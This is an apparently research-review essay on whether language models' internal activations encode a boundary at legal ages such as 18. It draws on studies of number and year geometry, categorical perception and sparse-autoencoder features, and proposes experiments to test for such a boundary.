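In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread, though the prompt stated neither. The activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. When the researchers steered the activations in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the predictions reached a mean of 500 but were far too spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value.

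Sarfati and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish nine means spaced 50 units apart. Its accuracy rose from 87 percent in the first layer to 99 percent in the last. The classifier separated 400 from 450 almost perfectly, even though nothing about the number 425 makes it a boundary. Similarly, a probe can separate minors from adults even when ages lie on a smooth curve. They conclude that how a model encodes a value differs from how the value can be read out.

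An age curve may not carry over to new contexts. In one experiment, researchers fitted one curve for the mean and another for the spread, then added the two to predict the activations for new combinations of mean and spread. The predictions were wrong. Age and place might interact as mean and spread did, so a curve measured in arithmetic problems about Alice and Bob may have a different shape in a question about buying beer in Graz.

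### Ages on either side of 18, 21 or 65

No published study seems to have measured the spacing of ages around 18, 21 or 65 in a language model. Two studies compare younger and older people in ways that could be mistaken for such a measurement.

In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two models that take spoken input. They used 70 questions about activities that are riskier for children, such as repairing a lamp, and began each with a statement that the speaker was aged 6, 7, 29 or 30. The activations for ages 6 and 7 stayed very similar through all 28 layers, as did those for ages 29 and 30. The activations for ages 6 and 30 began to diverge at layer 7.

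Yang and colleagues interpret this as the models understanding the question differently for children and adults. A smooth age curve would also produce this result, since 6 and 30 are 24 years apart and the ages in each of the other two pairs are only one year apart. Comparing pairs with equal age gaps would distinguish the two explanations. If 15 and 20 were less alike than either 12 and 17 or 18 and 23, that would suggest a boundary between 17 and 18.

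The other study, *Developmental Geometry in Facial Embeddings* (Pattnayak, 2026), examined networks that turn photographs of faces into lists of numbers, not language models. In one of these networks, the average for ages 13 to 17 was 0.184 from the average for ages 6 to 12 and 0.283 from the average for ages 18 to 40. The gap between teenagers and adults is wider, but it is smaller per year of age, because the midpoints of those groups are 14 years apart, compared with 6 for teenagers and younger children. Teenagers' faces also mixed with both neighbouring groups. Among the ten images closest to a teenager's, about a third showed other teenagers, a third younger children and a third adults.

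### How to test the existing data

Llama 3.1 8B is free to download, and Wurgaft and colleagues link to their code, so other researchers could rerun the 909 prompts and measure the 90 gaps between neighbouring ages. They should use the full activations as well as the 64 components, because principal component analysis might discard a direction that separates minors from adults. Only 79 of the prompts have an answer below 18, so such a direction would add little to the overall variation.

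Researchers should compare the gap from 17 to 18 with the gaps on either side of it, because the spacing may change gradually with age. Tiblias and colleagues found that durations fit a logarithmic scale best, though they had also spaced their examples that way. On such a scale, the gaps between ages would shrink as age rises. Being the widest of the 90 gaps would not be enough to show that the 17–18 gap stands out, since any given gap has about a 1 in 90 chance of being the widest by luck, and also checking 21 and 65 raises the chance of a match to about 3 in 90.

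The prompts suit this test quite well, since the sums for 17 and 18 use the same ten differences and share nine of Alice's ten ages. Researchers could measure the gap once with the odd differences and once with the even ones to see whether the results agree. Sums about coins instead of years would show whether a wide gap has anything to do with age.

The same prompts are nearly useless at the token where Alice's age appears. All ten prompts about a 17-year-old Alice begin with the same words, so the activation at "17" is identical. That leaves one example per age and no way to estimate noise. A test at that token needs more sentences for each age, like the eight that Cacioli used for every number.

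Researchers could also use the two-question design from the research on dates, keeping the sums but replacing "How old is Bob?" with "Is Bob an adult?" They could then find the layer at which the two groups appear and check whether an evenly spaced age curve remains alongside them. If it does, they could move the activation along that curve to see whether the answer flips between 17 and 18 or changes gradually over several years.

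## Tests for a category boundary between neighbouring numbers

Cacioli looked for unusually wide gaps between the activations for neighbouring numbers, but did not test ages. All six models had an extra gap between 9 and 10, where numbers gain a second digit, but none had a detectable one between temperatures that people call cold and those they call hot. Since 17 and 18 both have two digits, these results suggest that models have no extra gap between them. That inference has several weak points, and a study of how models represent years gives another reason to doubt it.

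### Categorical perception in speech

The test comes from research on speech. In English, "b" and "p" differ in the delay between the release of the consonant and the start of voicing. The delay is near 0 milliseconds for "b" and near 60 for "p", with a boundary at about 20. Kutlu, Chiu and McMurray (2022), in *Moving away from deficiency models*, describe the traditional claim that listeners struggle to tell a delay of 40 from one of 60, which are both "p", but easily tell 10 from 30, although both pairs differ by 20 milliseconds. This pattern is called categorical perception. Alvin Liberman and colleagues first reported it in 1957 for sounds between "ba" and "da".

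Psychologists test for a category boundary with two tasks. In identification, people say which category a sound belongs to, and in discrimination, they say whether two sounds differ. Asking a chatbot whether a 17-year-old is an adult is an identification task. Measuring the distance between its activations for 17 and 18 is closer to discrimination.

A sharp switch in identification is weak evidence of how people hear the sounds. As Kutlu and colleagues point out, a listener who hears a sound as 60 percent "b" and always gives the likelier answer will say "b" every time. The answers then switch abruptly even though the hearing is gradual, just as a steep readout can turn a smooth age curve into a sudden "yes". Eye-tracking experiments support this explanation. When people heard a word between "beach" and "peach" and clicked on the picture of a beach, they still looked at the peach more often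 when the delay was 10 milliseconds than when it was 0. In a similar experiment with children aged 7 to 18, the older ones switched slightly more sharply between answers, yet their eye movements were more sensitive to small differences in sound.

McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, concludes from 50 years of such experiments that people encode sound largely continuously. The strongest forms of categorical perception have therefore failed even in speech research, where the idea originated. In language models, researchers can measure the encoding directly instead of inferring it from answers.

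### Why learning a category might widen a gap

There is a theoretical reason to expect steps in artificial networks. A network that sorts inputs into categories makes most of its mistakes near the boundary, so it gains most by representing inputs there precisely. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, express this as a cost that a good classifier keeps low:

½ ∫ (*F*cat(*x*) / *F*code(*x*)) *p*(*x*) d*x*.

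Here *p*(*x*) is how common the input *x* is, *F*cat measures how quickly the probability of each category changes around *x*, and *F*code measures how quickly the network's activations change. Where *F*cat is large, the network can lower the loss by making *F*code large too, which moves the activations for neighbouring inputs further apart.

They checked this on networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs of cats and dogs. They generated series of images that changed gradually from one category to another, and measured how far the activations moved from each image to the next. After training, the activations moved furthest near the category boundary, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. A later paper, *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025), showed that the peak of *F*cat is usually close to the boundary but not exactly on it.

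The size of the effect depends heavily on how sharp the category is. Suppose the chance *p* that a text treats someone as an adult rises with age along the same curve as the readout with steepness *k* in the earlier example. Then *F*cat = *k*²*p*(1 − *p*). If a network's sensitivity matched *F*cat exactly, the distance between two ages would be the integral of √*F*cat from one to the other. The gap from 17 to 18 would be 4.0 times as wide as the gap from 18 to 19 with *k* = 5, but only 1.03 times as wide with *k* = 0.5, because a vague category stretches many neighbouring gaps by nearly the same amount.

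Language models learn to predict text rather than to sort people into minors and adults, so the theory applies to them only to the extent that a person's legal status affects which words come next.

### The extra gap at 9/10 and 99/100

Cacioli tested chat versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5, along with the base version of Llama 3, which was not trained as a chatbot. The models have between 3.8 and 9.2 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Cacioli posted the hypotheses and analysis plan online before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis for the result it gives.

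In the main experiment, Cacioli put the numbers 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged each number's activations over four sentences, and measured the distances between all 136 pairs of averages. Cacioli then compared the smooth logarithmic formula with the one that adds a boundary term at 10.

The formula with the boundary did better in all six models, at every one of the 15 to 23 middle layers Cacioli had chosen for the main analysis. The same was true for the numbers 70 to 130 with a boundary at 100. The table shows how much the boundary term raised the correlation with the measured distances, averaged over those layers. A negative figure means the formula without a boundary did better.

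| Model | 9/10 | 99/100 | Cold/hot | Invented words in order | Names the digit category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 0.023 | 0.319 | −0.062 | 0.012 | No |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.032 | 0.305 | −0.069 | 0.004 | Not testable |
| Mistral 7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | −0.038 | 0.005 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | −0.027 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | −0.009 | 0.017 | Yes |
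| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | −0.039 | 0.007 | No |

The improvements at 10 look small because logarithms already predicted the distances well, with correlations of up to 0.93. At 100 there was more room to improve, since the best correlation without a boundary was between 0.14 and 0.44, depending on the model. The larger improvements at 100 therefore don't necessarily mean a much wider gap.

The gap from 9 to 10 ranged from 1.42 times the average of the other gaps between neighbouring numbers in Phi to 2.29 times in Mistral. At the control position of 15, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07. Purely logarithmic spacing would give a ratio of about 1.05 at 10, so it can't explain the wide gap.

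A regression on all the pairs points to a difference between one-digit and two-digit numbers in general. The boundary term explained an extra 5 percent of the variation in distance in chat Llama and 27 percent in Phi, with the other models in between. A model might represent 10 unusually because it is a round number, but that would affect only the 16 pairs that include 10, and in ten of those pairs both numbers are on the upper side of the boundary. In five of the six models, a fixed extra distance described the boundary better than a proportional stretch did.

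Even so, the arrangement of numbers is mostly smooth. In a companion study of numbers from 1 to 1,000, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) found that the logarithm of a number explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in distances between representations, while the number of digits explained 8 to 15 percent.

### Temperatures and invented words

Two further experiments tested for a boundary without a change in the number of digits. In the first, Cacioli used 18 temperatures from −20 to 100°C, with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C. The smooth formula did better in every model. Cacioli concludes that a change in the input format is enough to create a step, and that knowing a verbal category was not enough in this case.

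The second experiment replaced the numbers with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When nothing indicated the words' order, adding the boundary term changed the correlation by between −0.023 and 0.004. When a preamble listed the words in order, the term improved the correlation slightly in every model. Cacioli describes this effect as 3 to 10 times smaller than the effect at the number 10, but in the chat versions of Llama and Qwen it was about half as large.

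The preamble gave those words an order but no categories, so it is unclear what boundary the models could have found among them. The small improvements may just come from a bias in the test. If so, part of chat Llama's 0.023 at 10 could be bias too, though at the control position of 15 the result went in the opposite direction in all six models.

### A step in models that cannot name the category

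Cacioli also asked the chat models to classify the numbers, for example as having one digit or two. Gemma's answers switched sharply at 10, and Qwen's switched at 11 or 12. Chat Llama's answers changed gradually but never favoured "two digits", while Mistral and Phi showed no usable preference. All of them still had the extra gap at 10. Models with sharper answers didn't tend to have a stronger boundary in their activations (correlation −0.14), although six models are too few to rule out a connection.

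The failures may reflect the form of the question more than missing knowledge. Mistral's answers depended mainly on which option came first. In the companion study, it scored 50 percent, the same as guessing, when Cacioli asked which of two numbers was larger, but it got at least 99.9 percent right with the main study's prompts. A model that fails to say whether a 17-year-old is a minor might also do better with another wording, so researchers should try several before concluding that its answers don't match its activations.

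Four chat models compared numbers almost perfectly, so Cacioli could not use accuracy to test whether the boundary made comparisons easier. Cacioli instead measured confidence, the difference between a model's scores for the two possible answers. The models were more confident when the numbers were on opposite sides of the boundary than when they were equally far apart on the same side. The increase was only about 1 to 8 percent, and it was not significant for the closest pairs, such as 9 and 10. If a legal age limit had an equally weak effect, it would be hard to detect by comparing a chatbot's replies to a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old.

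### Does the model use the step?

To test whether the boundary affects comparisons, Cacioli shifted the activations of the chat version of Llama 3 along the direction of the probe for numbers below 10 while the model compared two numbers. Cacioli then did the same with ten random directions.

| Layer | Change in confidence | Change from random pushes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
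| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

Pushing along the direction at layer 5 clearly raised the model's confidence, while pushing at layer 8 lowered it, so the direction doesn't have one fixed meaning throughout the model. Pushing at layer 16 had almost no effect, even though the boundary is easier to see in the middle layers. The largest change was only about 8 percent of the model's usual confidence, which is around 8.

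Cacioli concludes that the layer where a structure is easiest to detect is not the layer where it most affects the model's output. The companion study found a similar pattern for the size of a number. In chat Llama, pushing along the direction that represents size had four times the effect of a random push at layer 5, but only 1.2 times at layer 23. In Mistral, the ratio fell only from 2.9 at an early layer to 2.3 at a late one.

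The design probably exaggerates the difference between layers. The length of the push was proportional to the length of the probe's weight vector, and a probe needs smaller weights when the two groups are further apart. The push was therefore likely to be weakest at the layers where the gap was widest. Random pushes also had less effect at later layers. Relative to them, the effect of the probe's push fell much less, from 70 times as large at layer 5 to 34 times as large at layer 23.

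Cacioli acknowledges that the model might already have copied the information to other tokens, or that late layers might use it in a form that a push along one straight line doesn't change.

### From digits to birthdays

The main legal age limits don't coincide with a change in the number of digits. From 17 to 18, 20 to 21 and 64 to 65, only the last digit changes. If digit count were the only source of steps, the age curve would be smooth at these ages. A limit at 10, such as the age of criminal responsibility in England and Wales, would be a poor test because the change from one digit to two could produce a step by itself.

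The temperature experiment is the main evidence that a category boundary without a digit change produces no step, but cold and hot are a poor substitute for minor and adult. People disagree about where hot begins, and the threshold differs between bathwater and weather. Cacioli also calls the boundary fuzzy. In the calculation with *k* = 0.5, a vague category widened the critical gap by only 3 percent, so the theory would predict almost no step for temperature but could still allow a large one at 18. The boundary of adulthood in text isn't perfectly sharp either, because age limits vary by act and place, but few people describe exactly 22°C as the point where anything changes.

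The negative scores for temperature do not rule out a category effect, because the fixed boundary term can hide a real step. A fairer reference point is Cacioli's control, which used temperatures from 35 to 51°C with no verbal boundary and gave scores between −0.054 and −0.065. The score for cold and hot was less negative than the control in Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi, considerably so in Qwen (−0.009 against −0.063). This difference could come from a slight category effect or from the different temperature ranges. A regression like the one for numbers would be a better test.

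The Llama 3 results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that steps come from the format of the input. Its tokeniser gives 9 and 10 one token each, yet the gap between them was 1.57 times the usual spacing in the chat version and 1.71 times in the base version. Cacioli takes this to mean that a change in the number of characters is enough to produce a step. But Llama's input doesn't include the characters inside a token, so it must have learned the difference from how people use the two numbers in text. Under many style guides, for instance, writers spell out numbers up to nine and use digits from 10.

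If a writing convention can produce a step between two numbers that are each a single token, a legal convention might too. Llama 3 also encodes 17 and 18 as one token each, assuming it tokenizes them like the other numbers up to 20 that Cacioli lists.

This experiment would not have shown a step at a legal age limit even if one exists. Cacioli's material included the numbers 17 and 18, but in sentences about counts, such as the number of observed cases, where reaching 18 has no legal significance. The models were also small by current standards, and Cacioli notes that larger ones might behave differently.

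### A landmark among the years

Research on years provides better evidence that a number can be special to a model because of what it means. Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 in *The Other Mind* (2025, presented at AAAI 2026). The larger models tended to rate years near the present as the least alike, and years in the distant past or future as much more alike. Every year in the range has four digits, so digit count cannot explain the pattern.

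They compared the ratings with three formulas. One used the difference in logarithms, and another counted how many digits have to change to turn one year into the other. The third measured distance from a reference year *R*, which the researchers set at 2025. For two years *i* and *j* on the same side of *R*, it is

|log|*R* − *i*| − log|*R* − *j*||,

and for years on opposite sides, the two logarithms are added. By this formula, 2015 and 2020 are 0.69 apart, while 1525 and 1530 are only 0.01 apart.

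The reference-year formula fitted the ratings of Llama 3.1 70B best, explaining 58 percent of the variation, compared with 49 percent for plain logarithms. But it was the best of the three in only six of the 12 models. Plain logarithms did better for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and counting digit changes did better for two of the Qwen models. For GPT-4o, the reference-year formula also fitted slightly better than the other two when the prompt called the same figures "numbers" instead of "years". Either GPT-4o treats a figure like 2019 as a year whatever the prompt calls it, or the formula captures something unrelated to time.

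Li and colleagues then looked for neurons, the individual units inside a layer, that respond more strongly to "Year:" than to "Number:" before the same digits. About 1 percent did, mostly in the middle and later layers. In several models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest at a particular year and rose on both sides of it. The pattern was clearest in the largest models. In one late layer of Qwen2.5 72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76 percent of the variation in activity for past years. They did not change these neurons' activity, so the experiment doesn't show that the neurons influence the ratings.

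The location of the landmark is also uncertain. The researchers estimated it from the ratings as 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini, 2012 for Qwen2.5 14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. Some of these years are close to a change in the tens digit, such as from 2009 to 2010, which may have influenced the estimates. But digit changes alone could not make the recent past stand out, because the tens digit changes every decade.

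The likely source is the training text, which contains a great deal about recent years and very little about 2400. Li and colleagues found a similar arrangement in three separate models that turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and the reference-year formula fit best in two of them. Eighteen might be a similar reference point among ages because people write so much about turning 18.

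Near a landmark such as the reference year, the gaps between years are wide on both sides and shrink gradually with distance. If 18 were a landmark of this kind, the gaps from 16 to 17 and from 18 to 19 would also be wide, so comparing the 17–18 gap only with its neighbours would understate the effect. A legal boundary should instead act as a step, widening the 17–18 gap alone, or at least far more than the gaps next to it.

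Researchers could test for both a step and a landmark by putting Cacioli's numbers into sentences about people's ages and comparing the results with those from the sentences about counts. On a purely logarithmic scale, the gap from 17 to 18 should be 0.94 times the gap from 16 to 17 and 1.06 times the gap from 18 to 19. A step would make the 17–18 gap clearly wider than the other two. A landmark would make all three gaps wider, after adjusting for the logarithmic scale, than those between neighbouring numbers from, say, 25 to 30.

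A finer test would have to give every age in months. In the companion study, Cacioli found that activations for the same duration in different units were less alike than those for different durations in the same unit. A jump in activations between "17 years and 11 months" and "18 years" could therefore come from the wording alone.

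## Learned features for adulthood and legal age

Sparse autoencoders trained on open models have produced features with labels such as "age restrictions and eligibility criteria". These features are decent evidence that models represent legal age as a topic. None is known to indicate whether a particular person has reached a limit, as a status feature would.

### How a feature gets its label

An activation in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a typical sparse autoencoder for that model has 32,768 features. The larger size follows from a hypothesis called superposition, which Google PAIR, a research group at Google, explains as the possibility that a model represents more features than it has neurons. The autoencoder calculates the strength of feature *i* as

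*fᵢ* = *g*(*eᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*),

where *x* is the activation, training sets *eᵢ* and *bᵢ*, and *g* turns low values into zero. To rebuild the activation, it multiplies each strength by a direction *dᵢ* and adds up the results, along with a constant.

Researchers can calculate which words a feature promotes. The model scores each possible next token *t* by taking the dot product of the last layer's activation and a vector *uₜ*, so the dot product of *uₜ* and the feature's direction *dᵢ* measures how much the feature directly raises that token's score. This calculation leaves out the feature's effects through later layers, so it is usually more informative for features in late layers.

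Another language model then writes the label, usually after reading the passages on which the feature is most active. In one version by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the model picks out interesting tokens, describes what the passages share, lists the tokens the feature promotes, and then writes an explanation.

### Features that promote legal words

Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, has pages for several that concern age limits.

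| Model and layer | Automatic label | Promoted words | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 26 | Age restrictions and requirements | "age", "legal", "emanc", "minors", "18", "majority", "consent" | 0.050% of tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Age restrictions and eligibility criteria | "adult", "adults", "age", "adulthood" | 0.056% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version, layer 11 | The "18" in demographic passages | Unrelated words | Under 0.001% |
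| Llama 3 8B, chat version, layer 25 | Age rules for buying alcohol or firearms | "majority", "legal", "18", "minimum", "21" | 0.016% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 17 | Age restrictions and parental consent | "underage", "age", "adult", "minors", "adulthood" | 0.167% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Adulthood and related experiences | "adult" in several languages | 0.378% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | Sentences mentioning specific ages | "eighteen", "sixteen", "adulthood", "puberty", "seventeen" | 0.033% |

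The first feature looks the most closely related to law, because its token "emanc" begins words such as "emancipated", which describes minors who are free of parental control. But all these words suit any passage about age limits, even one that isn't about a particular person. For example, both "18" and "majority" are likely after "Under state law, a person reaches the age of".

Several features promote words from both sides of an age limit. The Gemma 2 2B feature raises the score of "underage" by 1.38 and of "adult" by 1.29, whereas a signal that someone is a minor should favour "underage" much more than "adult". The Llama 3 feature raises the scores of both "18" and "21", so it probably concerns minimum ages in general.

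Two features that promote "adult" without "minor" are better candidates, one in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B and one in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma feature also lowers the scores of "kid" and "kids". The pages for these features don't show whether they are active when a sentence mentions a 19-year-old without using the word "adult".

### A feature for the words "the age of"

Most of these pages list no activating texts, but Neuronpedia's page for a feature in layer 7 of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, does. The feature is active mainly on the word "of" in phrases like "at the age of", and its strength is similar before "65" (47.93), "18" (47.35) and "5" (45.97). This shows that promoted words can be misleading, because the three that this feature promotes most, "adulthood", "maturity" and "consent", could pass for a description of legal age.

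The feature could not have distinguished those ages, because its activation at "of" cannot depend on a number that comes later. It activates at only 25.52 in "age of majority", about the same as in "the age of Trump" (24.43) and *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (up to 23.87). "Sail" and "Kali" are also among its ten most promoted words, presumably because of the phrases "Age of Sail" and "Age of Kali". It probably promotes "consent" because of the common phrase "age of consent".

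Labels are also unreliable. Four language models' labels for the Gemma 2 9B feature for "adult" range from adulthood in general to medical terms. Neuronpedia describes another Gemma 2 9B feature as concerning people under or over eighteen, but the words it promotes are mostly translations of "age". Neuronpedia also reports that a GPT-2 feature with a label about legal definitions of consent is active on 2.45 percent of tokens. Ordinary text discusses consent far less often than that.

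Even an accurate description of the texts that activate a feature does not show which similar texts the feature misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the new passages activated it too. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor resemblance does not explain the misses, because people judged 79 percent of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of the passages that did activate the feature.

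A feature that detects a meaning in one language can also miss it in another. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) selected features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The features whose labels described meaning missed the Serbian version up to four times as often as a reworded English one. Karne acknowledges that selecting on English and Russian probably exaggerates this difference. However, that selection cannot explain why the features missed Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin script. A feature that detects minors in English might therefore fail for a teenager writing in German.

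### How autoencoders cut a curve into pieces

A feature that is active only around age 18 may cover one short stretch of a smooth curve that represents age. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle, which has no boundaries. Two features would be enough to specify a point's coordinates if their strengths could be negative, but these autoencoders don't allow negative strengths. As the number of features increased from 4 to 8 to 24, the autoencoders divided the circle into shorter arcs, each with its own active features.

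The penalty on active features explains why. Suppose a point on a circle of radius 1 lies halfway between two feature directions that are an angle θ apart. Reconstructing it exactly from those two features requires strengths that add up to 1/cos(θ/2). With 4 evenly spaced features, the sum is 1.41. With 8 it is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01, close to the minimum of 1. Adding features keeps lowering the penalty, even though the circle stays the same.

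This could also leave no room for a status feature. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an autoencoder with 100 million features used so many of them on a single common curve that it discovered only 3 million separate things. If something similar happens in practice, an autoencoder might divide the age curve very finely and never learn a rarer signal for "too young to sign". But the autoencoders stopped dividing the circle early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real models resemble.

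Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found that no small, fixed group of features reproduced a whole curve. For calendar years, some features carried information about the decade, while others responded to the last digit and were active every ten years. A similar feature for ages would be active at 8, 18 and 28, so its activity at 18 would not indicate adulthood.

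They also mapped ages, using the sentence "They are 18 years old." with ages from 1 to 99. Before steering along such curves, they divided the activations into 5 to 10 groups and averaged each group. For ages, each group would span at least a decade, which is too wide to reveal a change between 17 and 18.

One feature in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B looks like part of the age curve. Neuronpedia lists "seventeen", "nineteen", "sixteen" and "eighteen" among the words the feature promotes, all with scores between 1.13 and 1.19, so it seems to cover the teenage years on both sides of the limit. The GPT-2 feature that promotes "eighteen" and "sixteen" may do the same.

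### Sharp edges that come from the autoencoder

An autoencoder can also create a boundary that the model doesn't have. Many autoencoders, including those for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and for Gemma 2 in the table, use JumpReLU for *g*, which leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero. Suppose *eᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ* equals a person's age minus 10, and the threshold is 7.5. The value rises smoothly from 7 at age 17 to 8 at age 18, but the feature's strength jumps from 0 to 8. Researchers can avoid mistaking this jump for a boundary in the model by comparing the values before the threshold is applied.

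Features can also split a category arbitrarily. A participant in *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automatic labelling, found one feature that responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state". A second feature responded only to "state". Each feature's explanation was accurate, and the participant noticed the problem only after comparing the two. An autoencoder might similarly learn one feature for the teenage years except 18 and another for 18 alone. Anyone looking only at the first would think that the model treats 18 as special.

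The opposite error is also possible, where an "adult" feature is inactive even though the model represents the person as an adult. Tian and colleagues describe a known problem called feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays inactive because a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active. This happens because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. At 18, a feature for "18-year-old" could therefore be active in place of the "adult" feature.

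### A test for a status feature

To identify a status feature, researchers would have to vary only the age in a sentence. The invented values below show how strongly different features might activate when an Austrian wants to buy vodka, for which Austria's age limit is 18.

| Kind of feature | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old enough to buy vodka | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
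| Smooth age with a JumpReLU threshold | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 20 | 40 |
| Piece of the age curve | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector of the token "18" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic of age limits | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All five are active at 18, so activating texts about 18-year-olds cannot distinguish them. A status feature should be about equally strong at 18, 30 and 50, and should change much more from 17 to 18 than from 16 to 17 or 18 to 19. That comparison should use the feature's values before any threshold is applied, at a token after the age, the place and the drink.

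In Chicago, the change should instead come between 20 and 21. A feature for legal adulthood in general should still change at 18 there, so researchers have to decide in advance which status they are testing for. An invented limit, like the one for hiring a boat, would again be a useful second check.

The feature should also respond when the sentence only implies an age. It should be as active for "a retired judge" as for a 50-year-old, and inactive for "a girl in primary school".

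*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a practical way to test explanations of features. For each proposed explanation, an AI agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched texts that should not, then revises the explanation if the results don't fit. For a status feature, some matched texts could differ only in changing the age from 18 to 17. Others could describe a debate about the voting age without mentioning anyone's age, to rule out a feature that responds to the topic.

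Researchers should then test any candidate that passes in a second, separately trained autoencoder. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual features differed greatly between autoencoders, although each autoencoder's features together described the same curves similarly. A feature found in only one autoencoder may reflect how that autoencoder happened to divide the activations. If no single feature passes, researchers could test groups of features, since the signal may be spread over several.

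The feature pages don't include such a test, but anyone can run one because the autoencoders are public. Neuronpedia now also lists autoencoders for newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. A feature that passes the test might still not affect the model's reply, so researchers would also have to steer the feature to check whether it does.

### Legal principles in Supreme Court cases

One project used probes instead of autoencoders to look for more abstract legal concepts. Its author had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 read 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases and score how much each opinion relied on five principles, such as free expression and due process. The author then gave models with 3 to 32 billion parameters the facts of each case, the legal question and the list of principles, and asked them how the court should rule. For every layer, the author trained a regression to predict Claude's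 scores from that layer's activation at the last token of the prompt.

For all the instruction-trained versions (those trained to follow requests) except Qwen 2.5 32B, the regressions beat more than 99 percent of those trained on shuffled scores. Regressions for the base versions did not consistently beat those trained on shuffled scores.

Steering gave mixed results. Adding a principle's direction to Gemma 2 27B's activations brought that principle into 11 of 25 opinions that had not mentioned it, but made it less prominent in 4. Subtracting the direction removed the principle from 5 opinions and made it more prominent in 7. Larger changes produced gibberish.

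The difference between base and instruction-trained models may reflect how they process the prompt more than what they know about law. At the last token, an instruction-trained model is about to generate an opinion that names the principles, while a base model may not process the prompt as a request. Base models do represent some legal concepts, since the features that promote "minors" in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B come from base versions. The sample was also small, and the models may have memorized the court's reasoning in cases as famous as *Roe v. Wade*.

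The principle scores run from 0 to 1 without a cutoff, so the project couldn't have found a boundary like the one at age 18. A version of the project for age limits could compare base and instruction-trained models at the token where a person's age appears, before either model generates an answer.

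## How a model compares a quantity with a limit

The most detailed account of how a language model compares a quantity with a limit is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, predicts where to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model represents the number of characters in a line as a position on a smooth curve and uses it to make a yes-or-no decision about starting a new line. A model could apply an age limit in a similar way, though no published experiment shows that one does.

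### A task that requires counting

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line length. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word wouldn't fit. The model receives tokens instead of characters, and the text doesn't state the maximum, so the model has to count the characters in the current line and infer the maximum from earlier lines. It then has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

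Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

In the example they examined most closely, the current line has 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, counting a space and a full stop, but only eight are left if the maximum is 50, as in the paper's opening examples. Haiku gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

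### The count and the width

A probe can predict the character count from Haiku's activations after layer 1 with an *R²* of 0.985. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 still form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation between them. Ten learned features cover the curve, each active over one range of counts, and the ranges get wider as the count rises.

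Because the curve twists, neighbouring counts can be well separated while all the activations stay about the same size. If 150 counts lay along a straight line, either the two ends would be extremely far apart or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish.

Two interventions show that the model uses this curve. When the researchers removed the six dimensions from an early layer, Haiku's predictions became much worse where a line break came next, but not elsewhere. They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example. If μ₄₂ is the average activation for 42 characters and μ*c* the average for another count *c*, the new activation is

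*x* − μ₄₂ + μ*c*.

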